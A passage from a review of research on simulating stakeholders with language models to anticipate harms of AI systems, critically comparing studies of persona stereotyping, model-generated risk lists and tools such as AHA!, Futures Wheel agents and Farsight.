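Using the interview format, or a surname instead of a label, reduced the number of marked words for all five models. These changes also generally increased diversity, except for the two models that did worst overall, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. The smallest model, OLMo 2 7B, did best, so a larger model is not necessarily better for this purpose.

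However, Lutz and colleagues had no self-descriptions by real people to compare with these texts. They assumed that race and gender alone should not make people's self-descriptions distinguishable. That is a reasonable standard for detecting stereotypes, but a prompt can also meet it by failing to convey the group. For instance, some surnames common among Black Americans led models to describe people living in France.

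A separate test did compare simulated survey answers with real people's answers. On OLMo 2 7B, the interview format brought the simulated answers closer to the real ones when the prompt also stated the group, but using surnames brought no clear improvement. The evidence for surnames is therefore mostly that they produce fewer stereotypes.

### What disabled personas leave out

Three studies of disabled personas show more concretely what is missing. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) had three models write social media posts as disabled people. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Persona-L, a system that lets designers chat with simulated people with Down syndrome. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues,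 2026) simulated four students, one of them autistic, working on a group assignment.

| Study | Simulated material | Compared with | Did disabled people take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombieri and colleagues | 1,080 posts by disabled personas | 1,250 Reddit posts by disabled people, and 1,080 posts by personas with no stated disability | Only through their existing posts |
| Wu and colleagues | Chats with personas with Down syndrome | What ten caregivers and professionals know from experience | No |
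| Park and colleagues | 120 runs of the group assignment | Non-autistic agents in the same runs | No |

Bombieri and colleagues found that more than 96% of each model's posts were positive in tone, while 53% of the Reddit posts were negative. A classifier detected signs of depression in about 47% of the Reddit posts but in none of GPT-4o mini's, even when the model was writing as someone with depression.

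The differences in vocabulary matter more for anticipating harm. Words that were significantly more common in the models' posts included "community", "inclusion", "journey" and "proud", while those more common in disabled Reddit users' posts included "job", "money", "doctor", "denied", "lawyer" and "debt". The models did mention barriers, and used "accessible", "inaccessible" and "stigma" more than the Reddit users did, but in the language of advocacy campaigns. Their posts tended to move from a challenge to personal growth and then to acceptance, whereas many real posts described an ongoing problem.

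Part of this contrast comes from the type of post. The models were prompted to write self-introductions, which people usually write cheerfully, while the Reddit posts came from six forums where people often ask for help, including one about depression. The models also wrote cheerfully as people with no stated disability, so disability did not cause the positive tone.

Comparing the two sets of simulated posts avoids this problem, because most of the prompts differed only in whether they said the persona had a disability. Mentioning a disability made the personas talk less about careers, dinners, festivals and hobbies, and more about inclusion, strength and advocacy.

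Persona-L retrieves material from published accounts of life with Down syndrome before it answers, which made its facts more accurate but added little about anyone's particular life. Wu and colleagues asked ten caregivers, therapists and other professionals to create personas and question them. The participants mostly agreed that the content was accurate, and they recognised the personas' mentions of visual schedules, checklists and Taylor Swift. But one called the result "just kind of one note", and several objected that the personas were always happy and never mentioned a struggle or a bad day. The answers were also too long and polished for the people the participants had in mind.

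Wu and colleagues had also given Persona-L a detector that checks each sentence for stereotypes. On the team's own test sentences, it scored 99% for stereotypes about Down syndrome. But participants complained most about the personas' constant cheerfulness. A detector that checks one sentence at a time can easily miss this, because a single happy sentence isn't a stereotype.

The participants were also outsiders, although they knew people with Down syndrome well. One doubted that their clients or their brother were good advocates for themselves, and somebody with Down syndrome might well disagree. The study shows that the participants found the personas unconvincing, but it can't show which struggles people with Down syndrome would have mentioned.

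Park and colleagues found a less positive stereotype. After each conversation between two simulated students, GPT-4o mini answered questions as each student. Non-autistic students reported treating their partner differently because of the partner's autism 77% of the time, but autistic students rated their treatment at 9.2 out of 10 and how differently others treated them at 2.2 out of 10. Autistic students reported difficulties because their partner was not autistic 76% of the time, while non-autistic students attributed difficulties to their partner's autism 35% of the time.

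The model's written explanations reconciled these answers by describing autistic students as easily overwhelmed, dependent on other people's patience and grateful for it, and by putting the job of adapting on the people around them. Many autistic people would dispute this picture. An autistic researcher proposed the idea of the double empathy problem, which holds that autistic and non-autistic people both cause the misunderstandings between them.

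The questions encouraged some of this, since many were directly about the effects of autism. Park and colleagues weren't trying to simulate autistic people accurately, and they had no answers from autistic students for comparison. Each student's profile was the same across runs except for whether the student was autistic, so the study shows what the model associates with the word "autistic".

### Whether questioning recovers the details

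A self-description may be a poor test because nobody asks follow-up questions. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) let 19 experienced interviewers ask them. Each interviewer brought an anonymised transcript from their own research, wrote a description of a similar participant, and questioned GPT-4 Turbo in that role for 30 to 45 minutes. The suggested prompt included a request for lived experiences, anecdotes and "detailed, non-generic responses".

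At first, many people were surprised by how much the model got right. A researcher who had studied technology for older people recognised the complaint that care-home residents have no control over their routines. This is encouraging if the aim is to list common concerns.

As the interviews went on, the researchers noticed gaps in the model's answers. The answers averaged more than 350 words, but one interviewer said they had detail without depth. In a study of gig work, the model's answers included an "unsafe neighborhood" but not what made it unsafe or for whom, so the researcher couldn't analyse how race and gender affected workers' safety. Real ride-share drivers had told another researcher about specific incidents, such as a car breaking down on a Saturday evening. In a study of accessibility, human participants often recognised their needs only gradually, by describing their daily routines,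 whereas the model's answers began with a finished list of concerns.

When one researcher gave the model a more detailed persona with extensive background, it mostly repeated the description back. Another researcher compared a low-income Latina student from Texas admitted to an Ivy League university with a successful applicant whose background she left out. The model gave the unspecified applicant resources and a supportive family, but described the Latina student's community in terms of what it lacked. The researcher worried that this overlooked the community's strengths.

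The interviewers who made these judgments knew they were talking to a machine, and many were sceptical from the start. Kapania and colleagues didn't count the incidents or obstacles that appeared in the real transcripts but not in the simulated ones. They also tested only one model, now several generations old.

Some interviewers did get the model to tell concrete stories but doubted whether the stories were valid evidence. That objection rules out using the stories to learn what happened to someone, but it is weaker when the aim is to anticipate harm, because a team can check whether an invented incident could happen. For example, a story about a missed deadline could lead a team to a real fault in its system.

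### From a missing detail to a missed harm

Foreseeing a specific harm usually means combining facts about a person's life with facts about the system. For the claimant with a fluctuating illness, those facts include what she wrote on the form and what is in her doctor's letter. A persona that talks about its journey towards acceptance mentions neither document. A generic persona worries about unfair decisions, and one defined by its label says its illness is part of who it is. All three might sound convincing, but none gives the team the facts it needs.

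A grateful persona could even lead the team to dismiss a harm it had already thought of. If the benefits agency planned to telephone autistic claimants every week to check on them, an autistic persona like those in Park and colleagues' simulations would probably describe the calls as considerate. But some real claimants might find them patronising, or find the telephone so hard to use that they miss a call and lose a payment.

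The studies give better support for the claim that simulated people leave out details of their lives than for the claim that these omissions lead to missed harms. Bombieri and colleagues show that simulated posts contain less about money, work and medical care than disabled people's own posts, although the type of post explains some of the gap. The caregivers and interviewers noticed similar omissions. But none of these studies asked simulated and real people to anticipate harms from the same system, so the link to missed harms is an inference. Debt might be missing from a persona's introduction but still come up when someone asks how a delayed payment would affect the persona.

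Wang and colleagues came closest to testing whether simulated stakeholders can anticipate harms. They asked models to anticipate the harms of an invented app that lets people rent other people's personalities, but they measured only how varied the answers were. Across this and two other questions, every model could reach its widest variety without demographic labels. Random personas with details such as a cat named George usually produced the most varied answers, partly because some answers repeated those details.

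A team that only wants more ideas may therefore have no reason to ask a model to speak as a blind or non-binary person. But these comparisons included no human answers, so they can't show whether any persona named the harms that blind or non-binary people would. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people in different social positions may notice different harms.

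## Simulated stakeholders listing risks on their own

Researchers can directly test whether a simulation can name harms by asking a model and a group of people to list the harms of the same AI system, then comparing the lists. Only a few studies have come close to this, and none set out to recruit the people the system was most likely to hurt. They are therefore better evidence on whether a model can add to the harms a team would think of than on whether it can stand in for a minority.

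### Crossing stakeholders with errors

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), short for "Anticipating Harms of AI", presents an early tool of this kind. The tool starts from a grid with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each way the system could go wrong. For each cell, a program writes a vignette, an unfinished story that puts the reader in the stakeholder's place. In one vignette about a hiring system, the reader is an applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified, and the text breaks off at "you may be harmed because". A person or a language model then finishes the sentence.

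The researchers tried the grid on five systems, one each for screening job applicants, assessing loans, moderating online content, checking workplace email for toxic language and diagnosing disease. They wrote the stakeholder list for hiring by hand, and for the other four systems they edited lists that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, generated. The hiring list included the applicant's family, future applicants, and applicants from racial, ethnic and gender minorities. The 16 columns came from four two-way choices. An error could be a false alarm or a miss, and could happen once or repeatedly. The vignette could describe the error as severe or not state its severity, and could name a kind of harm, such as financial strain, or leave it open.

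Three crowdworkers, from a pool of 98, and three runs of GPT-3 completed each vignette. This produced 4,113 examples. The researchers judged 7% of them to be nonsensical or not harms. They sorted the rest into more than 50 kinds of harm and counted how many kinds the crowdworkers and GPT-3 each found per stakeholder on average.

| System | Crowd | GPT-3 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email monitoring | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
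| Content moderation | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Disease diagnosis | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Loans | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

The crowd and GPT-3 found about as many kinds of harm as each other, and together they found more than either did alone. But the combined set had six answers per vignette instead of three, and six answers from the crowd alone would also have covered more kinds. Buçinca and colleagues did not compare the combined set with six crowd answers. The two sources also tended to list different harms, which is better evidence that they complement each other. The crowd wrote more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and stereotyping, while GPT-3 wrote more about poor service, well-being and lost money or opportunities. This difference was significant for every system except the hiring one.

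Counting kinds of harm also hides detail. One answer in the hiring scenario was that "your salary might be lower than it should be". Another described someone who is hired on the system's mistaken recommendation, soon loses the job, and then struggles to get unemployment benefits back. Both answers belong to the same category, but the second is far more useful to a team.

The grid's main strength is that it makes a team consider errors it might otherwise skip. In content moderation and email monitoring, false accusations led to more examples of lost jobs and opportunities, while failures to catch toxic messages led to more examples of people being demeaned or stereotyped. A team that worried only about false accusations could miss the second kind of harm. But every column describes a fault, so the grid has no place for harms from a system that works as intended. If ill people stopped claiming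 benefits because they did not want a machine to read their medical letters, that harm would not fit in any cell.

The researchers also interviewed nine professionals who work on responsible AI, seven of them at one large technology company. The professionals first brainstormed harms themselves, then looked through the tool's list. All nine found sensible harms that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the content moderators, whose job is already stressful, and another said that teams often overlook an applicant's family and friends. This is encouraging evidence that such a tool can help professionals identify who might be harmed. Some of the professionals also worried that they would end up reading through hundreds of harms instead of thinking them up themselves.

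The crowdworkers were mostly writing about people unlike themselves. Only 15% of those who answered believed that an AI system had ever harmed them, and the researchers did not match workers to the stakeholders they wrote about. A White crowdworker might complete a vignette about a Black applicant, much like the outsiders who imitated group members in Wang and colleagues' study of free-text answers. The comparison with GPT-3 therefore shows how a model differs from outsiders, but not how either differs from the stakeholders themselves.

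### Six agents and a Futures Wheel

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest comparison so far between risks listed by a model and risks listed by people. It uses the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method from 1972. Participants write a new development in the middle of a page and its possible consequences in a ring around it. They then add the consequences of each of those in a second ring, and repeat the step for a third. With the benefit-screening system in the middle, one chain might go from "the system flags forms that don't match medical letters" to "payments stop while staff check" to "people lose trust in the welfare system".

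The researchers chose four systems at different stages of development:

- a companion chatbot for lonely people, a product already in wide use
- a soft toy that answers children's questions about science, which companies were testing in homes
- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, which companies were trying out on a small scale
- a "death app" that would match people seeking assisted dying with providers, which existed only as a concept

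Six simulated participants each built a wheel for every system without seeing the others' answers. All six were copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and their instructions differed only in the attitude to AI they were given: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. The researchers added these attitudes to get a better balance of risks and benefits, because more than 90% of the final consequences in a pilot without them were risks. None of the participants answered as a lonely person, a parent or a bereaved relative, so strictly speaking they are not simulated stakeholders, and the study tests what a model can list from a general point of view.

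In the third round, the team prompted the agents for systemic consequences, which can spread widely and affect markets, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The agents then labelled each one a risk or a benefit, and another model removed duplicates. The team repeated the process 30 times per system. The average number of consequences per run ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot, which reduced to 27 to 47 distinct risks. A run took about two minutes and cost about seven cents.

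When the researchers pooled the results, the number of new risks began to level off after about 20 runs, and the mix of topics hardly changed from run to run. This is what we would expect from a tuned model if the argument from training is right. GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences per run in an early test, but with all three models tested, most consequences were social and almost none were environmental.

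For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople in the United States built wheels alone on a website. The experts had relevant jobs, such as teachers for the toy and psychologists for the griefbot. In each group, 24 people worked unaided (six per system), and the other 18 could ask an AI for suggestions. The paper gives conflicting totals for how many risks people produced, but its published lists contain 14 to 20 risks per system from the unaided participants, or 66 in all. The agents' representative lists contain 21 to 31 per system, or 103 in all.

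### How experts rated the two lists

Another 170 professionals rated the agents' risks, and 120 more rated the people's, without knowing where the risks came from. The raters included developers, designers, lawyers, healthcare workers and people who make decisions about AI systems. The table compares the agents' risks with those from unaided participants for the three systems with detailed results. Every row except the first uses a five-point scale.

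| Average rating (agents / people) | Toy | Griefbot | Death app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that called the risk systemic | 86% / 68% | 78% / 52% | 78% / 63% |
| Severity | 3.69 / 3.44 | 3.68 / 3.40 | 3.78 / 3.54 |
| Likelihood | 3.79 / 3.71 | 3.71 / 3.12 | 3.79 / 3.81 |
| Plausibility | 3.81 / 4.06 | 3.86 / 3.57 | 3.73 / 4.04 |
| Novelty | 2.88 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.78 | 2.88 / 2.98 |
| Need to learn more before using it | 3.60 / 2.54 | 3.63 / 2.75 | 3.65 / 2.95 |

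Fröhling and colleagues summarise the people's risks as less novel but more likely and more severe than the agents', but these ratings don't fit that summary. The agents' risks scored slightly higher on severity for all three systems. On likelihood, they scored higher for the griefbot and about the same as the people's for the toy and the death app. None of the differences in novelty was significant. Experts more often called the agents' risks systemic and found the people's risks much easier to understand, and these are the clearest results.

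The first of these results partly shows that the model followed its instructions, because the third prompt defined "systemic" much as the raters did. Being systemic is also a poor standard for finding harms to minorities, since it favors widespread risks. Seven specialists interviewed by the researchers, from fields such as child–computer interaction and palliative care, set aside some risks because those risks seemed to concern individuals. One argued that family conflicts over assisted dying were not systemic without evidence of wider disruption. By the same reasoning, a fault that stopped payments only to people with fluctuating illnesses might not count as systemic, however badly it hurt them.

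### What each side missed

Fröhling and colleagues did not match the lists item by item, so they report no figure for harm recall. But they published the lists, and comparing them shows that each set clearly omits harms found in the other.

| System | In the agents' list but not in unaided people's | In unaided laypeople's list but not in the agents' |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Professional expertise in mental health becomes scarce | Users end up on lists or lose their jobs |
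| Toy | Profiling that starts in childhood leads to lifelong discrimination | Children get ahead of their class and become bored or frustrated |
| Griefbot | Fraud using AI avatars becomes endemic | Users' real memories become distorted |
| Death app | Inconsistent national laws lead to more illegal activity | Failed attempts lead to lawsuits |

The agents did best on harms that spread through institutions. The specialists called the agents' list comprehensive, and one said it framed some risks in a way they had never considered. The list also covered fraud and the profiling of children, risks that a product team should know about and that no unaided participant described.

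Laypeople noticed what would happen to a particular person more often than the agents did. The best example is the distorted memories, a risk central to what a griefbot does. A bereaved person who talks to an imitation of their mother every day may gradually lose track of what she actually said. The agents listed 31 griefbot risks, including overloaded courts, investor wariness and the decline of mourning rituals, but none about remembering the dead person. For the companion chatbot, the agents did foresee leaks of confidential information about users' mental health, but the consequence they gave was a loss of trust in digital mental health services, whereas a layperson wrote about people losing their jobs.

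Some of these gaps depend on how strictly we match the items. The agents' list for the toy includes a mismatch between educational content and learners' needs, which a lenient judge could count as covering the bored child. But a teacher reading it would not learn that the problem might be a child who already knows the lesson. The published lists are only samples of the agents' output, so distorted memories could have come up in one of the 30 runs.

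The design probably removed many personal harms, because only the third ring of each wheel went on to the final list, and the prompt for that ring required effects on society. In the benefits example, the stopped payments are in the second ring, so the list would contain only the loss of trust. A team using this method would do better to keep all three rings. Based on the specialists' comments, Fröhling and colleagues similarly recommend starting from individual experiences and working up to society.

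The laypeople's lists were far from ideal, and a model could have left out some of their risks without missing much. They gave "society could collapse" as a risk of griefbots and a fall in sales as a risk of the toy. Four of their nine risks for the death app were setbacks for the app or its maker, such as a bad reputation.

Only two of the agents' 103 risks single out disadvantaged people, described as "marginalized populations" and "vulnerable populations", and neither specifies who these people are or how the harm would reach them. None of the 66 risks listed by unaided people mentions a minority, so those risks would make a poor reference list for measuring harm recall.

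The seven specialists added 19 risks and described more specific harms. They warned that using the toy to interest girls in science could provoke a backlash in societies with strict gender roles, and that the death app could steer women towards assisted dying where they have little access to healthcare or social support. They also pointed out that a child might tell only the toy about abuse, so no school or police force would hear of it. Finally, they noted that discarded toys would add to electronic waste. Neither the agents nor the other participants had listed any environmental risks.

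Fröhling and colleagues suggest giving future agents more varied backgrounds, such as a caregiver or a member of a marginalised community. This would make them simulated stakeholders and might help them identify more specific harms. But earlier studies found that such personas tend to replace the details of people's lives with stereotypes or the language of advocacy, so adding more groups would not necessarily supply the missing knowledge.

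AI suggestions may also have changed what laypeople wrote. Unaided participants wrote some of their griefbot risks in the first person, such as "I would make worse decisions in my life". Participants who could ask for suggestions listed eight risks, including that grief support systems would wither and that the church's role would diminish. None of the eight was in the first person or mentioned memories. Each group had only six people, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to collect people's own ideas before showing them a model's.

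### Broad prompts and repeated answers

An earlier study came closer to measuring harm recall, although that was not its purpose. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write short stories about the harms of generative AI in the news. They started from an existing typology of 10 broad themes and 50 specific types of harm, which researchers had built from scenarios that people wrote. At first they gave GPT-4 only the themes and had it write ten stories for each.

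For nine of the ten themes, the stories left out at least one type of harm in the typology. Of the ten stories about well-being, for example, nine dealt with mental harm, two with addiction and two with reputational damage, but none with physical harm. Ten stories are too few to prove that GPT-4 would never mention physical harm, but the model clearly favoured a few familiar harms when it chose which ones to include.

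The researchers solved the problem by naming the specific harm in each prompt. GPT-4 wrote three stories for each type of harm, and the researchers dropped 11 of the 50 types after checking whether the stories showed the intended harm. This was sensible for their purpose, but it meant that people had anticipated the harms and the model only illustrated them. A benefits agency could do the same with a list of harms from claimants' organisations. It would get vivid examples, but its list would be no more complete than the one those organisations gave it.

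In the rest of the study, GPT-4 rewrote each story as if the EU's transparency rules for AI applied, and 234 people rated the versions. They judged that the rules would reduce harms to workers and to people's well-being but do little about harms to social cohesion and security.

### Predicting how laypeople would rate a harm

In a follow-up, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the human ratings with ratings from a model. They wanted to find good combinations of policies against three harms of AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. People could not rate every combination, because the 31 measures that laypeople had proposed against political manipulation alone can be combined in more than two billion ways (2^31).

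The team matched the model to people's judgments by choosing its prompt, without further training. They started with the 234 stories from the earlier study (117 pairs with and without the rules), which six or seven people each had rated for severity, plausibility and how many people the harm would affect. They tried different models and prompts until the scores followed the human averages as closely as possible. The best was OpenAI's o3-mini with instructions to act as a panel of five judges: a venture capitalist, a concerned citizen with children, a media executive, a forecaster and a professor. The team then chose the combination of judges that best fitted the human ratings.

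They tested the result on 18 stories about the three harms, with new ratings from 109 Americans. The model's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. These are good results, but 18 stories leave a lot of uncertainty, and the usual confidence interval for the severity correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.9.

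The model could predict the average rating even though individual raters disagreed strongly. Agreement between raters in the original data was only 0.07 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The model's errors were larger for stories on which people disagreed more. Barnett and colleagues see this as a sign that the model represents the average person, which is what they wanted for assessing policy. Such a model may not show a team whether one group would find a harm much worse than others do.

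The researchers did compare demographic groups among the 109 raters, who were half women and half men, and half White and half people of colour. They found no significant differences between groups across several types of harm, and the model's ratings were not significantly closer to those of any group. This is evidence against large differences, but the test was too small to find moderate ones. About 13 of the raters were Black and each person rated six stories, so an average story had about four ratings from Black participants. If individual ratings typically varied by one point on the five-point scale, the average of four ratings would be uncertain by about half a point.

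The topic also made group differences less likely, because the stories were about harms to society in general, such as misleading news, and did not centre on any one minority. People of different races might agree about these harms and still disagree about a system that wrongly accuses Black claimants of fraud more often than other claimants. Barnett and colleagues recommend looking for finer differences before using the method in practice, and adding safeguards for the people who would be worst off.

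They also oppose simulating public opinion without human data to anchor it. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) presents a method for comparing how different stakeholders view the risks of an AI system. The method has no such anchor, because all its stakeholders are synthetic. If its simulated patient and simulated doctor disagree, a team learns that the model associates the two roles with different concerns. The team would still have to ask real patients and doctors whether they disagree in that way.

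### Why a good rating is not enough

Expert ratings are the most common evidence for the quality of a model's risks, but they cover only the risks already on the list. In the invented benefits example, experts could rate every harm the simulation found as highly plausible, and their ratings would not show that it had missed most of the harms specific to the ill claimants. Asking experts what is missing, as Fröhling and colleagues did with their seven specialists, is a better test, but it depends on what those experts know.

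Plausibility ratings also tend to favour familiar risks. Anyone can believe that an AI system might leak data, which is why one of the specialists dismissed that risk, saying "data breaches happen all the time". A harm that depends on how two offices exchange letters may seem far-fetched to a developer even when it is obvious to a claimant. A developer doing the rating could easily score the generic risk above the harm the team needed to hear about.

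Novelty has a similar problem. Raters in the Futures Wheel study scored it by how much they agreed with the statement "I have not heard about it before". A harm that disabled people have complained about for years would count as novel if the designers rating it had never read those complaints. The score would then reflect the designers' ignorance and would not show that the model had discovered anything. A high score can still be useful to a team with the same gap in its knowledge.

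A comparison with laypeople avoids some of these problems, but volunteers are rarely the people most exposed to a harm. Of the 24 laypeople who built a Futures Wheel unaided, 16 were White and 16 were 45 or older. The researchers recruited them for a mix of backgrounds and reported gender, age, education and ethnicity, but not whether the people who assessed the griefbot had recently lost someone or whether those who assessed the death app were seriously ill. Children, the toy's main users, did not take part.

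Both this study and the 2026 policy study recruited laypeople through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants need a working internet connection, free time and reasonable English, so a claimant whose phone company has cut them off after six weeks without benefits is unlikely to be among them.

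## Simulated risks as a starting point for human sessions

Even if a model is a poor substitute for affected people, its output might help people think of more harms. A team could generate a list of risks and ask a group to add to it. The simulation then doesn't need to be as accurate, because people can ignore its mistakes and fill some of its gaps. But discussing the list takes time and attention away from the group's own concerns.

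Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct test of this idea. They generated risks with a network of simulated stakeholders, compared them with risks identified by practitioners, and then used the simulated risks to start sessions with young chatbot users.

### How the network builds and ranks a list

The program builds its list of stakeholders by having each role propose others, and draws an arrow from each role to those it proposed. It then deletes the weakest arrows and breaks any loops, keeping the strongest arrows where it can. The version that performed best was a small-world network, in which most arrows connect closely related roles and a few connect distant groups.

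Each role becomes an agent, a copy of the model with its own instructions, and the agents list risks in rounds. Before each new round, each agent receives the risks that the agents directly upstream of it listed in the previous one. A separate agent removes duplicates between rounds.

The last step ranks the risks by who raised them. Zhou and colleagues expected the most original risks to come from roles that connect otherwise separate groups, and they measured this with betweenness centrality. For a role v,

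B(v) = sum over all pairs of other roles (s, t) of the share of shortest paths from s to t that pass through v

A risk's score is the sum of B over every role that raised it. Suppose the arrows in the benefits example run from developer to caseworker to welfare adviser, and from the adviser to a landlord and to a claimant with a fluctuating illness.

| Role | Pairs of roles it connects | B |
|---|---|---|
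| Welfare adviser | Developer and caseworker, each to claimant and landlord | 4 |
| Caseworker | Developer to adviser, claimant and landlord | 3 |
| Developer, claimant, landlord | None | 0 |

A risk that the adviser and the caseworker both raise scores 7, while one that only the claimant raises scores 0, however serious it is. The claimant can't pass it to the adviser, because risks travel only in the direction of the arrows. Any role at the end of a chain has the same problem. Those will often be the roles the program found last, which may include the people a team was most likely to overlook. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that one-way influence is a simplification, but they don't discuss how the ranking affects people at the edge of the network.

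### Scoring only the risks that people had already named

The first evaluation used 244 risks that 45 practitioners had named for a companion chatbot in workshops without a starting list. For each of these risks, Zhou and colleagues used embeddings to find the five simulated risks closest in meaning, then checked the pairs by hand. They found a match for 108 of the 244, or 44%. Five experts also rated risks for plausibility, likelihood, severity, novelty, ease of use, and how specific they were to this kind of system.

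This recall figure seems to count matches with any of the systems compared, including simpler ones, so the network alone may have found fewer risks. But checking only the five closest candidates could have missed some matches. The study doesn't describe the 136 risks that matched nothing, so we can't tell whether the simulation missed harms to minorities more often than other harms.

Zhou and colleagues then compared quality using only the matched risks, and apparently gave each simulated risk the rating of the practitioner's risk it matched. Leaving out the unmatched risks can hide much poor output. Suppose a simulation lists 100 risks, of which 20 match a practitioner's and average 4 out of 5, while the other 80 are vague and would average 2. The simulation would score 4, but the full list that a team had to read would average only 2.4.

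The selection also excludes any simulated harm that no practitioner thought of, because it has nothing to match and so gets no score. Yet finding such harms is the main reason to run a simulation. "Novelty" here therefore means how unusual a risk seemed among those that practitioners had already named. One simulated risk with the top novelty score of 5 was the simulated parent's worry about unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier research had described this harm, and the practitioners' list includes social isolation caused by over-reliance.

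The scores are still useful for comparing versions of the method, as long as we remember which risks they cover. All the network-based versions in this table except the last rank risks by betweenness.

| Version | Combined quality (1–5) | Novelty (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Several agents without a network | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, five fixed roles | 3.19 | 2.36 |
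| Small-world network, 30 fixed roles | 3.73 | 3.12 |
| Random network, expanded from five roles | 3.78 | 3.22 |
| Small-world network, expanded from five roles | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Same network, ranked by number of connections | 4.05 | 3.18 |

The number of roles affected novelty more than the network's shape, which Zhou and colleagues emphasise. With five fixed roles, the small-world network's output was barely more novel than a single prompt's. Letting the network find more roles added 1.12 points, while replacing a random network with a small-world one added only 0.26. The raters scored novelty on a three-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to five points, so the differences look larger than they were in the original ratings. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

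To anticipate harm, a team should first simulate a wider set of people. Refining the connections between them matters less, and ranking them by those connections could lead the team to overlook some of them again.

### Eleven teams and two lists

In the second evaluation, 40 young and mostly non-Western chatbot users worked in 11 teams of three or four. Half used chatbots several times a day, and thirteen said technology had already harmed them, for example through misinformation, surveillance or addiction to social media. Every team read a short report on the risks of a companion chatbot and then built a Futures Wheel with three rings of consequences. The report contained risks identified by practitioners for five teams and the same number of simulated risks for the other six.

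| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list | Simulated list |
|---|---|---|
| First-order consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-order consequences | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third-order consequences | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The simulated list helped teams name more of the later consequences of immediate harms, but not more of the immediate harms themselves. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper thinking. It could be valuable for the benefits agency, because a claimant losing their flat is a later consequence of a stopped payment.

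But the researchers counted and categorised the teams' risks without rating them, so some of the extra ones could be far-fetched. The teams with the practitioners' list also averaged 5.2 risks at every level, which would happen if they mostly wrote one further consequence for each risk. Much of the gap could therefore come from a difference in how teams understood the exercise.

The comparison is also very small, with five teams in one condition and six in the other. The paper reports no significance test and no figures for individual teams. If teams in the same condition typically differed by five risks, the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 5.5 would run from about −1 to 12. Two teams with unusually high counts, about 32 risks each, could account for the whole gap.

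Even if the gap is real, the simulated list may have helped people, or the practitioners' list may have held them back. The study can't separate these explanations because no team started without a list. The experiment is modest evidence that a simulated list is a better starting point than one from practitioners. It doesn't show that simulated stakeholders are as good a source as real ones, because no team started from a list written by people the chatbot might seriously hurt, such as isolated users or people with a history of psychosis.

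A strength of the study is that its participants were frequent users of the technology, came from backgrounds that risk research often neglects, and wrote the final risks themselves. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they involved no other kinds of stakeholders at this stage, such as clinicians or social workers.

### Who was in the network

Four of the network's five starting roles are professional, and the fifth is end users. Zhou and colleagues single out several roles as important bridges, including a mental health researcher, a policy maker, a clinical pharmacist, a product manager and an IT manager. A parent is the only one they discuss who is not there for work.

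Professionals who work with several groups do learn things that a developer wouldn't. The simulated pharmacist, for instance, warned that a chatbot could misinterpret medication instructions. But knowing about a group is different from belonging to it. Zhou and colleagues say that non-obvious risks often fall disproportionately on marginalised people, and give this as a reason to measure novelty separately. They did not test whether the risks that scored high on novelty concerned those people.

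The two reports that the teams read allow a rough comparison. The practitioners' list included the risks that training could produce a single "meta-culture" that excluded minority cultures, and that the chatbot might exclude users with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The published part of the simulated list refers only to unfair advice for "some groups". The paper omits some of the simulated list, and the missing part may be more specific. The practitioners' workshops also included civil society advocates for vulnerable groups, which could explain why their list named particular ones.

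Zhou and colleagues found that expanding from five general roles scored slightly higher on novelty than expanding from 30 detailed ones (3.48 versus 3.42). They conclude that teams don't need to spend much effort on a long starting list. But their longer list also contained mostly professional roles, so the result doesn't show whether adding affected groups is worthwhile. The agency could add "claimant with a fluctuating illness" to its starting list in a few seconds.

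They also suggest using the network to decide whom to recruit. If a simulated mental health advocate is an important bridge, organisers have a reason to invite people with that experience. This could help a team justify the expense of recruitment, but a ranking that favours bridges would tend to get advocates invited before the people they speak for.

### Helping developers think about other people

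A list may be most useful to people who would otherwise not think about harm. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for people who build AI applications by writing prompts. Before designing it, the researchers interviewed ten such people at Google. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while writing a prompt.

Farsight adds a warning symbol to the page where the developer writes the prompt. It compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and displays the ones closest in meaning. If the developer wants to go further, a language model builds a tree that branches from the application to its possible uses, then to the people involved in each use, and then to the possible harms for each of them. The developer can edit, delete or add to any branch. Some boxes contain only a question, such as "increased labor?",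 to encourage additions.

The researchers tested Farsight and a simpler version on 42 people at a large US technology company, half of them software engineers. Afterwards, participants were better at identifying harms by themselves, and their comments suggested they paid more attention to end users and to consequences beyond the immediate ones. Testing people without the tool is a good design because it measures what they learned rather than how well they copy a model's suggestions. But the test doesn't show whether they would identify the harms that affected people would name.

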